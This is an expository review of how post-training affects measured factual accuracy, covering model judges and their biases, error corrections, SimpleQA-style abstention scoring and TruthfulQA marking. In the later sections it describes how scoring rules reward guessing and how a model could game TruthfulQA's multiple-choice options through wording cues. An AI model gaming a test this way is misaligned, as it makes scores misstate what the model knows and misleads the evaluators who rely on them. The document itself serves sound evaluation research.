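(Accuracy in %, with lenient marking. The intervals come from resampling the items.)

The 30-point loss can't be a marking error of the same kind. At the end of training, 10.6% of the replies in that task contained no valid category, often because the model had invented one, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% named a valid category that was wrong. Even if every invented category counted as right, accuracy would be about 74%, nearly 20 points below the start. The 16-token limit didn't cause the loss, because every valid category is shorter than that. Most of the smaller loss on tool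 calls was also real. Of the 45 calls that the starting model got right and the trained model got wrong, 35 failed because the trained model named the wrong stock symbol.

This is good evidence that preference training can hurt performance on one task but not another, but weak evidence about factual recall. In the extraction task the answer is in the passage, and in the other two the model has to follow a format or classify a request. The study also covers only one small model, trained on artificial preference pairs with changes to a tiny part of its weights. Training started from a fine-tuned checkpoint, not a base model.

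### How model judges mark

A model judge is a language model that marks answers. In the simplest set-up, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and must output "True" or "False". Some judges are prompted to reason first. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes the SimpleQA judge, which labels each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". TruthfulQA came with a judge trained for that test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges mark more accurately with a reference answer than without one.

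Feng and colleagues compared these methods on answers from five question-answering systems, including GPT-4, using 384 human marks.

| Marking method | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Word-overlap F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Judge with reference, right or wrong | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Judge with reference, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |
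| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The judges still rejected many right answers, partly because the reference list they relied on was incomplete. About 30% of the sampled answers that the original test marked wrong were factually right. Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, a method that accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the rest against Wikipedia passages retrieved using only the question. FactForm rejects fewer right answers, though it gives slightly more credit to wrong answers than the yes-or-no judge does.

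Judges also respond to style. Earlier studies summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for a similar weakness with pairs of correct and false answers. One pair has a plain, correct answer about what happens to hair and nails after death and a false one that begins "It is an indisputable fact". Other false answers cite an invented paper or have professional formatting.

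These biases could make the measured alignment tax too small or too large. A preference for long answers would hide a loss in accuracy if the chat model writes whole paragraphs, while a preference for confident answers would exaggerate the loss if the model hedges. But many of the studies asked judges to choose between two answers, and such preferences probably matter less when a judge only has to compare one reply with a key.

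*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is the longer of two, minus its accuracy when the right answer is the shorter. Testers should hide from the judge which model wrote each reply. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to answers and found that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, acting as judges, preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as a language model's.

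### Correcting for the judge's errors

To find out how a judge treats the base model and the chat model, people have to mark a sample of replies from each. For each model, the tester then computes the true-positive rate $t$, the share of right replies that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate $f$, the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a judge could be 93% accurate on both models while rejecting right answers from one and accepting wrong answers from the other.

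If the model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge's raw score is $p = \theta t + (1-\theta)f$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

In the invented example below, the models are equally accurate, but the judge rejects more of the chat model's right answers.

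| Invented example | Base model | Chat model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Right replies accepted ($t$) | 90% | 80% | |
| Wrong replies accepted ($f$) | 5% | 5% | |
| Judge's raw score | 56% | 50% | 6 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Both corrected with the base model's rates | 60% | 52.9% | 7.1 |

The unequal error rates create a false tax of six points. Correcting both scores with the base model's rates enlarges it, because the correction divides any difference between the raw scores, false or real, by $t - f$, which is 0.85 here. Equal error rates would not create a false tax, but they would shrink a real one. If $t$ were 90% and $f$ were 5% for both models, a true loss of ten points would be measured as 8.5.

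*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. $t - f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's replies but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model put it 0.2 points behind, with an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful.

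Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the accuracy on the human-marked sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. On the biology questions, this favoured the better model, but put its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. When $t - f$ is low or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the most flattering correction.

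Even with a good judge, the human sample limits the precision. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong replies that people have marked. Suppose that the test in the invented example has 2,000 questions and that people mark 100 right and 100 wrong replies from each model. If the two estimates are independent, the corrected tax has a 95% margin of error of about 9.0 points. Ignoring the judge and using only the human marks on 200 random replies per model would give a margin of about 9.6. A sample of this size can expose a false tax of 20 points, but it can't establish a real one of three.

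## Counting refusals and "I don't know" on tests of knowledge

To judge how many answers a model withheld ($A$ in the first section's formula), a tester needs a separate count of the questions the model left unanswered.

### Three grades and four scores

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, the best-known test that counts refusals and "I don't know" replies. It has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that two people reached independently. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A model judge gives each reply one of three grades.

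| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst and, less certainly, van Dijk |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know", or advice to search the web |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on only two. But "not attempted" covers different kinds of reply. *Cortex* (2026), which uses the same three grades, gives that grade to admissions of ignorance, refusals and answers too vague to check.

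Let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and $N$ their total. Testers use four scores.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | $c/N$ |
| Accuracy when attempting | $c/(c+i)$ |
| F-score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies | $2c/(2c+2i+n)$ |
| Penalty score, with $p$ points off for each error | $(c-p\,i)/N$ |

A model can raise its expected F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. This threshold is lower than the even chance that Wei and colleagues give when they point out the problem. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers to $N$ questions, the F-score is $2c/(N+c+i)$, so one more attempt with a chance $q$ of success raises the expected score whenever $q$ is greater than $c/(N+c+i)$. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance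 of being right.

The penalty score closes the loophole, but someone has to choose $p$, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. But with $p = 1$, which deducts one point per error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2 and GPT-4o scores −22.6.

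*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), one of several tests that followed SimpleQA, cut it to 1,000 questions by correcting wrong answers and removing near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded). It also changed how hedged replies are graded. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect, and a reply that settles on the right candidate after mentioning several now counts as correct. Both changes favour a model that hedges or thinks aloud, so a tester comparing two models should grade both by the same version of the rules.

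*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so the models' training data probably included them. This makes the test useful for measuring a factual cost, because alignment can only make a model lose facts it has already learned. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, is the source of one of the reported costs examined later.

### What more abstentions do to each score

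Suppose a base model attempts all 100 questions on a test and gets 40 right. Base models with a few-shot prompt tend to attempt every question, because the solved examples rarely include "I don't know". The chat version attempts 60 questions and gets 36 right.

| Invented example | Base model | Chat model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, unattempted | 40, 60, 0 | 36, 24, 40 | |
| Overall accuracy | 40% | 36% | 4 |
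| Accuracy when attempting | 40% | 60% | −20 |
| F-score | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Penalty score, one point off per error | −20 | 12 | −32 |

(The figures stand for percentages on a much larger test.)

The chat model does worse on overall accuracy but better on the other three scores. Its wrong answers fall from 60 to 24, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than a ninth of a point.

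Neither accuracy figure measures lost knowledge. The chat model may have forgotten nothing and declined 40 questions, 4 that the base model got right and 36 that it got wrong. Or it may have forgotten those four facts and been right to decline them. Both cases produce the counts in the table. If the chat model could answer $w$ of the 40 questions it declined, it can state $36+w$ facts to the base model's 40, a net loss of $4-w$. There is no net loss if $w$ is four or more, but if $w$ is zero the net loss is four facts, even though the chat model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 20 points higher.

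Published scores have the same ambiguity. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of all questions right and GPT-4o got 34.4%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude Opus 4 got 54.1% right and GPT-4o got 35.5%. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, so these figures don't show which model knows more.

### Finding the answers that a model withholds

The most direct way to estimate $w$ is to ask the model for its best guess. Wei and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. If the chat model then gets five of its 40 unanswered questions right, it has 41 right answers to the base model's 40, and its four-point deficit disappears.

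Some of the five may be lucky guesses. On a four-option test, blind guessing would get about ten of the 40 right, enough to hide a real loss of four facts. Open questions leave less room for luck, but about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and a model that knows only the decade has a one in ten chance of naming the right year. The base model could also benefit from luck, because it attempted every question. Luck becomes a serious bias when the tester presses one model for guesses and lets the other abstain. The tester should therefore give both models the new prompt on all 100 questions, which also shows whether it changes answers the chat model had already given.

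Repeated sampling asks each question many times and counts how often the model answers correctly. The result depends heavily on how many correct answers count as knowledge. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer but guesses it correctly in 5% of attempts. If at least one correct answer in eight attempts is enough, the model gets credit with probability $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, and 40 such questions would add about 13 facts that it doesn't know. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) guards against this by counting a question only if the model answers it correctly in every run. But that rule can miss facts the model does know. With eight runs, a fact that the model states correctly 90% of the time would pass only 43% of the time.

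Most studies use a standard somewhere between these two. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) counts a fact as known if the model's share of right answers exceeds a fixed threshold, and as unknown only if the model is never right. The paper acknowledges that any such estimate is difficult. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes eight answers per question and requires a majority to be right, but leaves out replies that its judge can't mark as right or wrong. A model that said "I don't know" seven times and gave the right answer once would pass, because only the right answer would count. Leaving out these replies made little difference in that study, where they were under 5% of the total, but it could matter for a chat model that declines 40% of the questions.

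No voting rule can detect a lucky guess that the model repeats every time. But when Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, the answers that models gave more often were more likely to be right.

Results from the same eight-answer method suggest that $w$ is more than zero. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, frontier models such as GPT-5 could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when shown the text that originally surrounded them, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't state directly. The study doesn't compare models before and after post-training, so it doesn't show how much of this recall failure post-training causes. But it suggests that testers should let a model reason before concluding from an unanswered question that it lacks the fact.

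Another option is to compare the models at equal attempt rates. The tester ranks each model's answers by confidence and keeps the same number of top answers from both. Repeating this for every number of attempts gives a curve of error against share attempted. Deleting 40 of the base model's answers at random would leave it with about 24 right out of 60 and make the chat model's 36 look much better than it is, because the chat model could skip the questions it found hardest. The table continues the invented example, with best guesses filling in the chat model's last 40 answers.

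| Most confident answers kept | Base model right | Chat model right | Base model's error rate | Chat model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 18 | 25% | 10% |
| 40 | 26 | 29 | 35% | 28% |
| 60 | 34 | 36 | 43% | 40% |
| 80 | 38 | 39 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 40 | 41 | 60% | 59% |

At 100 answers the order no longer matters, and the two models are almost level. This row comes closest to comparing knowledge, though it includes lucky guesses. The chat model's lead is largest among the top 20 answers, which suggests that post-training mainly improved how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the chat model had also lost facts, the curves could cross, with the chat model ahead at low attempt rates and behind at high ones, and a single average over the curve would hide the crossing.

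The curve's weak point is its measure of confidence. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstate their confidence. Overstatement alone doesn't distort the curve, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. But a base model may not state a useful confidence at all, so the tester may have to use token probabilities or repeated sampling instead. If the tester measures the two models' confidence in different ways, a gap on the left of the curve may reflect the measures rather than the models. It is safer to use the same measure for both.

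All these methods assume that the model will answer if asked in the right way, which may be less true of safety refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93.18%. The score was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures what Claude Fable 5 knows, because the lower one counts every refused question as unknown and the higher one includes another model's answers. Testers should count safety refusals separately from "I don't know", since they are almost no evidence that the model lacks the facts.

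Tests of abstention need similar care. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) counts an abstention as appropriate if the right option is missing from the list and as false if it is present. A model that declines because it doesn't know the answer is therefore marked as making a "false abstention" whenever the right option is listed. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* also removes the right option, but it looks separately at questions the model had always answered correctly before, which comes closer to testing whether a model's abstentions depend on what it knows.

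### The argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why chat models confidently state falsehoods. They compare two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser gets the higher expected score, because an abstention earns nothing and a guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On this view, developers who tune their models to do well on such tests would be training them to guess.

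An ordinary test can also hide an alignment tax if post-training has taught the model to guess more. Newer tests still mark abstentions as incorrect. *Composition Collapse* (2026) does so whenever the question is about a real-world fact from before the model's training cutoff.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target $t$ in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $q$ of being right can then expect

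$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $q > t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and a target of 0.9 means nine. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of two, but its formula gives three.) The older practice of negative marking is a special case. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tells models that an error on a question with $N$ options costs $1/(N-1)$ points, so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. With four options, this is a target of 0.25.

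Explicit targets give testers another way to plot the error curve. They can run the test with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and record the attempts and errors at each target, without measuring confidence directly. This works only if the model adjusts its behaviour to the target. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models do.

Other researchers have mostly accepted the argument about incentives but disputed its scope. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading is never to abstain, but adds other causes of overconfidence, including human feedback that rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. If that is right, new scoring rules would fix only part of the problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a model that knows nothing gains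 by guessing, than for open questions, where a model needs some knowledge to gain by guessing. It also notes that a change in scoring affects training only where the benchmark is also used as a training reward.

The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, not that real models learned to guess for this reason. Their behaviour varies more than a shared incentive would suggest. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 left 5.4% of the questions unanswered, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same developer, left 59.6% unanswered. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because it ignores degrees of uncertainty and treats a small error like a large one. They defend it as better than having no "I don't know" category.

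### Scores from benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalty score with $p=1$. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and models are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per hundred questions. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. In the invented example, this rate would fall from 100% for the base model to 37.5% for the chat model.

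At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and scored roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the best overall score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would therefore have come fourth. For the same reason, post-training that erased facts could raise the score, provided the model stopped guessing at the answers it no longer knew.

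Scores have since risen a good deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A fall between versions therefore doesn't mean a model got worse.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its score isn't among the top three, so its accuracy must be below 50%. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!*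 reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in accuracy and overall score but only 15th in avoiding wrong answers.

Developers now publish abstentions too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference is within the margin of error. A test graded only as right or wrong would have shown a gain in factual accuracy. The extra right answers may reflect new knowledge, or facts that Mythos 5 had but withheld. Best guesses from both models would help distinguish these explanations.

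A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a model was wrong and how often it was unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, got 60.1% right on an internal set of hard questions and was unsure on 12.9%. The other 27% were wrong, for a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 33. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right, but without its share of unsure replies we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain came from answering more questions. None of these published figures includes a base model, so they show how abstention affects factual scores but don't measure an alignment tax.

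The three grades also work only for short answers. A long reply can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and a model can silently omit a fact it is unsure of, which would not be counted as an abstention. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, notes that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but it also made many more claims, which raises the chance of at least one error per reply. Results from short questions may not carry over to long replies. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions on their own and within a longer request, and found systematic disagreements between the answers. A chat model that matches its base model on SimpleQA could still be less accurate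 in the longer replies that post-training encourages.

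## Reading TruthfulQA scores: hedged answers and wording cues

SimpleQA grades unanswered questions separately, but TruthfulQA counts them as truthful. A chat model can therefore beat its base model on TruthfulQA without giving any more correct answers. The multiple-choice versions leave little room for abstention, but the wording of the options can reveal which one is true.

### The questions and the marks

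Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to catch "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

Lin and colleagues kept the 437 filtered questions partly because GPT-3 failed them, so a later model that makes different mistakes will tend to do better on them even if it is no more truthful in general. On a truth scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3 averaged 0.21 on all the questions and 0.28 on the 380 unfiltered ones.

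In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and a person gives it one of 13 labels. Each label has a fixed truth score, and an answer counts as truthful if its score is at least 0.5. A similar set of labels covers informativeness. The labels treat hedging and abstention very differently.

| Reply | Truth | Informativeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | 0.0 | 1.0 | False, informative |
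| "I have no comment" on the same question | 1.0 | 0.1 | Truthful, uninformative |
| If you smash a mirror, you smash a mirror | 1.0 | 0.0 | Truthful, uninformative |
| Not sure, but people use around 10% of the brain | 0.2 | 0.7 | False, informative |
| Not sure, but the harm from a falling penny depends on its speed | 0.8 | 0.7 | Truthful, informative |

Adding "I'm not sure" to an answer doesn't change whether TruthfulQA scores it as truthful. Only a complete abstention or an empty reply, such as the tautology about the mirror, counts as truthful whatever the question. Some vague answers also count as informative. The reply about what would happen if a penny fell on you from the Empire State Building is scored as both truthful and informative, although it barely answers the question.

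A full report gives the share of answers that are truthful, the share that are informative, and the share that are both. Subtracting the combined score from the truthful score gives the share of answers that are truthful but uninformative. The person who served as the human baseline scored 94% for truthfulness and 87% on the combined score. Lin and colleagues estimate that people who read the marking instructions would still disagree with 2% to 6% of the marks, so a gap of a point or two between models may come from the marking.

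### A gain of 38 points without any training

Lin and colleagues ran the same GPT-3 model with six prompts. The default prompt contains six trivia questions with answers. One asks for the square root of a banana and is answered "I have no comment", so even the default prompt includes one example of abstaining. The "helpful" prompt adds an instruction to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

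| Prompt for GPT-3 175B | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful", in the style of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| Default | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% | 5.5% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% | 11.7% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| "Helpful" | 58.1% | 21.4% | 36.7% |

The helpful prompt raised the truthful score by 37.7 points over the default. Uninformative answers account for 34.5 of those points, and the combined score rose by only 3.2, which is close to the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with 817 questions. The model's weights were the same under both prompts. A paper that tested a base model with the default prompt and its chat version with the helpful one could therefore report a 38-point gain in truthfulness from post-training, even if post-training had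 no effect.

If GPT-3 had declined questions at random, its combined score would have fallen to about 12%. Instead, the share of its informative answers that were true rose from 19% to 34%. Either it mainly declined questions it would have answered falsely, or the warning about myths corrected some of its answers. The helpful prompt both encourages declining and warns about myths, so we can't tell from the scores which caused the rise. A user would see far fewer falsehoods with this prompt but hardly any more facts. GPT-3's combined score was higher with the question alone, with the blog post and with the chat prompt.

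The truthful score can also make a weak model look good. The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned to answer questions, was truthful on 58.0% of questions, level with GPT-3 under the helpful prompt, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues are best known for finding that larger models were less truthful. Within the GPT-3 family, the truthful score fell from 37.0% for the smallest model to 20.4% for the largest, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

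### InstructGPT with permission to decline

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and their own models on TruthfulQA with three prompts: the solved trivia questions, the instruction from the helpful prompt, and both together. They also tested each stage of post-training separately. In the table, the first figure is the truthful score and the second is the combined score. Trained judge models assigned both scores.

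| 175B model, % | Trivia examples | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 / 25.1 | 57.0 / 22.6 | 43.8 / 24.2 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 51.5 / 27.1 | 66.5 / 25.7 | 85.2 / 20.6 |
| After preference optimisation | 75.5 / 75.2 | 87.9 / 38.2 | 94.4 / 58.8 |
| The same, with pre-training text mixed in | 71.2 / 68.9 | 81.5 / 49.4 | 61.0 / 31.5 |

Fine-tuning on the trivia examples alone raised the truthful score by 23.1 points but the combined score by only 2.0. Almost all of the gain in the truthful score came from uninformative answers, as it did when GPT-3 received the helpful prompt. After preference optimisation, however, the combined score was three times GPT-3's, and abstention can't explain that gain because only 0.3% of answers were truthful but uninformative.

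Adding an instruction that the model may decline to answer, alongside the trivia examples, raised the preference-trained model's truthful score from 75.5% to 94.4% but lowered its combined score from 75.2% to 58.8%. The model stopped giving some of the true answers it had given before. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models, when given this permission, err on the side of being truthful and uninformative, and that GPT-3 is less good at this. The exception is the version trained with pre-training text mixed in, whose truthful score fell to 61.0% when it received both the examples and the instruction.

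The same instruction raises the model's truthful score by 19 points and lowers its combined score by 16, so a tester could find either a gain or a loss depending on the score used. Neither change reflects learning or forgetting, since the weights stayed the same.

Preference training may also have taught InstructGPT to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers' rewards for humility had this effect, but they did not test this on TruthfulQA. If it holds there, some of InstructGPT's answers may resemble the one about the penny, which counts as both truthful and informative. The combined score would then overstate how often the model gives a definite factual answer.

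### Errors by the trained judges

Human marking is expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, called GPT-judge, to do it. The training data were about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had marked. They trained a second judge to mark informativeness. To test how well GPT-judge would mark answers from an unfamiliar model family, they trained copies without that family's answers and compared the copies' marks with the human ones.

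| Answers marked | Agreement with human marks | Agreement if every answer were marked false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 95.1% | 41.9% |
| Human participant | 89.5% | 6% |
| GPT-3 175B, chat prompt | 88.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-3 175B, blog-post prompt | 79.8% | 64.3% |

The judge's accuracy fell by 16 points between the short default answers and the long blog-post answers. Lin and colleagues say that it does poorly on answers of several sentences and tends to misclassify qualified answers, mixtures of true and false statements, and indirect replies. For example, it marked a careful answer about swallowed glass as false. The answer was that the glass passes through the body if the particles are small but causes damage if they are larger.

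Such errors would penalise a chat model that writes long, qualified answers, but the judge also makes errors in the other direction. It gave the blog-post answers a truthful score of 40.5%, compared with 35.7% from human markers, so it overestimated truthfulness overall. The informativeness judge has a strong bias towards labelling long answers informative. It agreed with people on 86.2% of the blog-post answers, slightly less often than if it had labelled every answer informative (87.0%).

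These biases matter for InstructGPT's results because preference training changes the style of the answers. The trained judges gave the preference-trained model a combined score three times GPT-3's, or 2.7 times with pre-training text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also had people mark the answers, and they describe the gains in that marking as "small but significant". Their summary says that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the human marking, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The trained judges gave that InstructGPT model a slightly lower truthful score than GPT-3 (29.7% against 31.2%) but a clearly higher combined score (28.5% against 19.3%). The 175B model therefore seems to improve on GPT-3, but probably by less than the table shows.

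Comparing a base model's score from one paper with a chat model's score from another can also mislead. With trivia examples in the prompt, GPT-3 175B was truthful on 20.4% of questions when Lin and colleagues used human markers and 20.6% when they used their automated judge, but on 28.4% in Ouyang and colleagues' test. Mixing scores from the two papers could make the gain from alignment look about eight points larger or smaller.

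### The multiple-choice versions

Many later papers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA to avoid marking free-form answers. There are three such versions, and a score reported only as "TruthfulQA" may come from any of them.

MC1 presents one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets the question right if it gives the true answer the highest likelihood. MC2 uses the whole set of true answers $T$ and false answers $F$ listed for the question. Its score is the share of the probability that falls on the true ones:

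$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} p(a \mid q)}$$

The binary version pairs one true answer with one false answer, so blind guessing scores 50%.

MC2 can change when MC1 doesn't. In the invented example below, post-training makes the model three times as likely to say that nothing happens.

| Answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" | Marked | Probability before | Probability after |
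|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks (the true option in MC1) | True | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Nothing in particular happens | True | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| You get seven years of bad luck | False | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| You will be unlucky | False | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The model is right under MC1 both times, because the answer about the mirror breaking is still ranked first. Its MC2 score rises from 5/11 to 7/13, or from 45% to 54%. The rise could reflect a stronger rejection of the superstition, but it would be just as large if the model had become more likely to use the word "nothing" on every subject.

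A model could also do well on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple classifier could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues explain in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) that a model could game the options by picking the odd one out and eliminating paraphrases. In the mirror example, the two answers about bad luck mean nearly the same thing. If only one option is right, both of these must be wrong, which leaves the answer about breaking.

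A model can use this trick only if it sees the options together. It doesn't in the original procedure, where the tester computes the likelihood of each answer separately, but it does when a tester shows a chat model the whole list and asks for a letter. If the base model receives the options one at a time, the chat model has an advantage unrelated to truthfulness. Turner and Kurzeja's result shows how far the trick could raise a score, but it doesn't show how often models use it.

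In January 2025, Stephanie Lin, James Chua and Owain Evans responded with the binary version, which they recommend as the default. With only two options, there is no odd one out. It still has a problem if true answers are worded differently from false ones.

### Six wording cues

Namjoo and colleagues tested the binary version for such differences. It has 790 answer pairs because 27 of the original questions lack a suitable false answer. They described each answer by six features unrelated to its subject: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how many hedging words it contains relative to its length, how many words it has, how long the words are, and how varied they are. They then trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, to predict whether an answer was true. They left the question out of the model's input and tested the model only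 on pairs not used in training.

It classified 68.9% of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Negation did most of the work.

| Features available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All six | 68.9% |
| Without hedging words | 68.0% |
| Without answer length | 68.4% |
| Without the number of negations | 62.5% |
| Without either negation feature | 58.2% |

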